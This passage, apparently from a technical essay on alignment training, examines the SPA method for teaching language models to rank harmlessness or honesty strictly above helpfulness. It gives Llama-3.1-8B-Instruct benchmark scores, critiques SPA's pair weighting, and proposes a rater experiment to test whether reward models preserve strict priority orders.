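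Huang and colleagues' SPA builds the priority order into the training pairs. The language model writes several answers, scores them for harmlessness or honesty and for helpfulness, and writes an improved answer. The method keeps a request only if the improved answer beats all the others on both criteria and the scores don't vary too much. In each training pair, the preferred answer scores higher on harmlessness or honesty, or ties on that and scores higher on helpfulness. The model learns from these pairs without a separate reward model.

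Here are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using average scores from GPT-4o. Ordinary fine-tuning means training the model to imitate example answers.

| Test set | Criterion | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | harmlessness | 9.62 | 9.68 | 9.90 |
| | helpfulness | 5.23 | 5.57 | 7.14 |
| WildGuard | harmlessness | 8.22 | 9.79 | 8.85 |
| | helpfulness | 6.09 | 3.20 | 6.22 |
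| HoneSet | honesty | 6.30 | 6.11 | 7.75 |
| | helpfulness | 7.75 | 7.66 | 7.83 |

SPA improved both criteria on all three test sets, but that is not evidence of strict priority. On WildGuard, answers from ordinary fine-tuning were much more harmless than SPA's, so a judge who put average harmlessness strictly first would prefer ordinary fine-tuning, despite its low helpfulness. SPA does better only if its harmlessness score of 8.85 is already above the threshold at which helpfulness starts to count.

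The training method also gives little weight to some of the most informative pairs. SPA weights each pair by the difference between the answers' total scores, raised to a power. If one answer scores 8 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and another scores 3 and 8, both total 11, so the pair has a weight of zero. The model learns nothing from this pair, even though the first answer is much better under the priority order. And because the improved answer must score higher on both criteria, the criteria never conflict in pairs that include it. The gains may therefore come mostly from learning to write answers that are better in every way.

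### A test with known priorities

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on the choices of people known to follow a strict order of priorities and then tested whether the model preserves that order. The closest evidence comes from LORI, where two ranked rewards predicted simulated doctors' choices slightly better than a single reward did.

A direct test could start with answers whose harmlessness and helpfulness are already known. Researchers would pay one group of raters to put harmlessness strictly first, and use golden questions to check that they did. A second group would treat harmlessness as worth five units of helpfulness. The answers in each training pair would differ by at most four units of helpfulness, so both groups would give the same labels if they made no errors.

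A standard reward model would then be the same whichever set of labels it was fitted to, apart from randomness in training. On new pairs where the harmful answer is six units more helpful, it would have to be wrong about one of the groups, and the experiment would show which. The researchers could then add pairs with wider gaps, a few at a time, to find how many are needed before the reward model predicts both groups correctly.

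They should also use the reward model to pick the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 new answers, and ask the strict group to compare each winner with the most helpful harmless answer in the same set. If the strict group rejects more of the winners as the sets get larger, optimisation is weakening the priority order. Repeating this with a cost model, a capped helpfulness score and SPA would show which delays the failure longest. Repeating it with a mixed group of raters would show how much of the loss comes from pooling.
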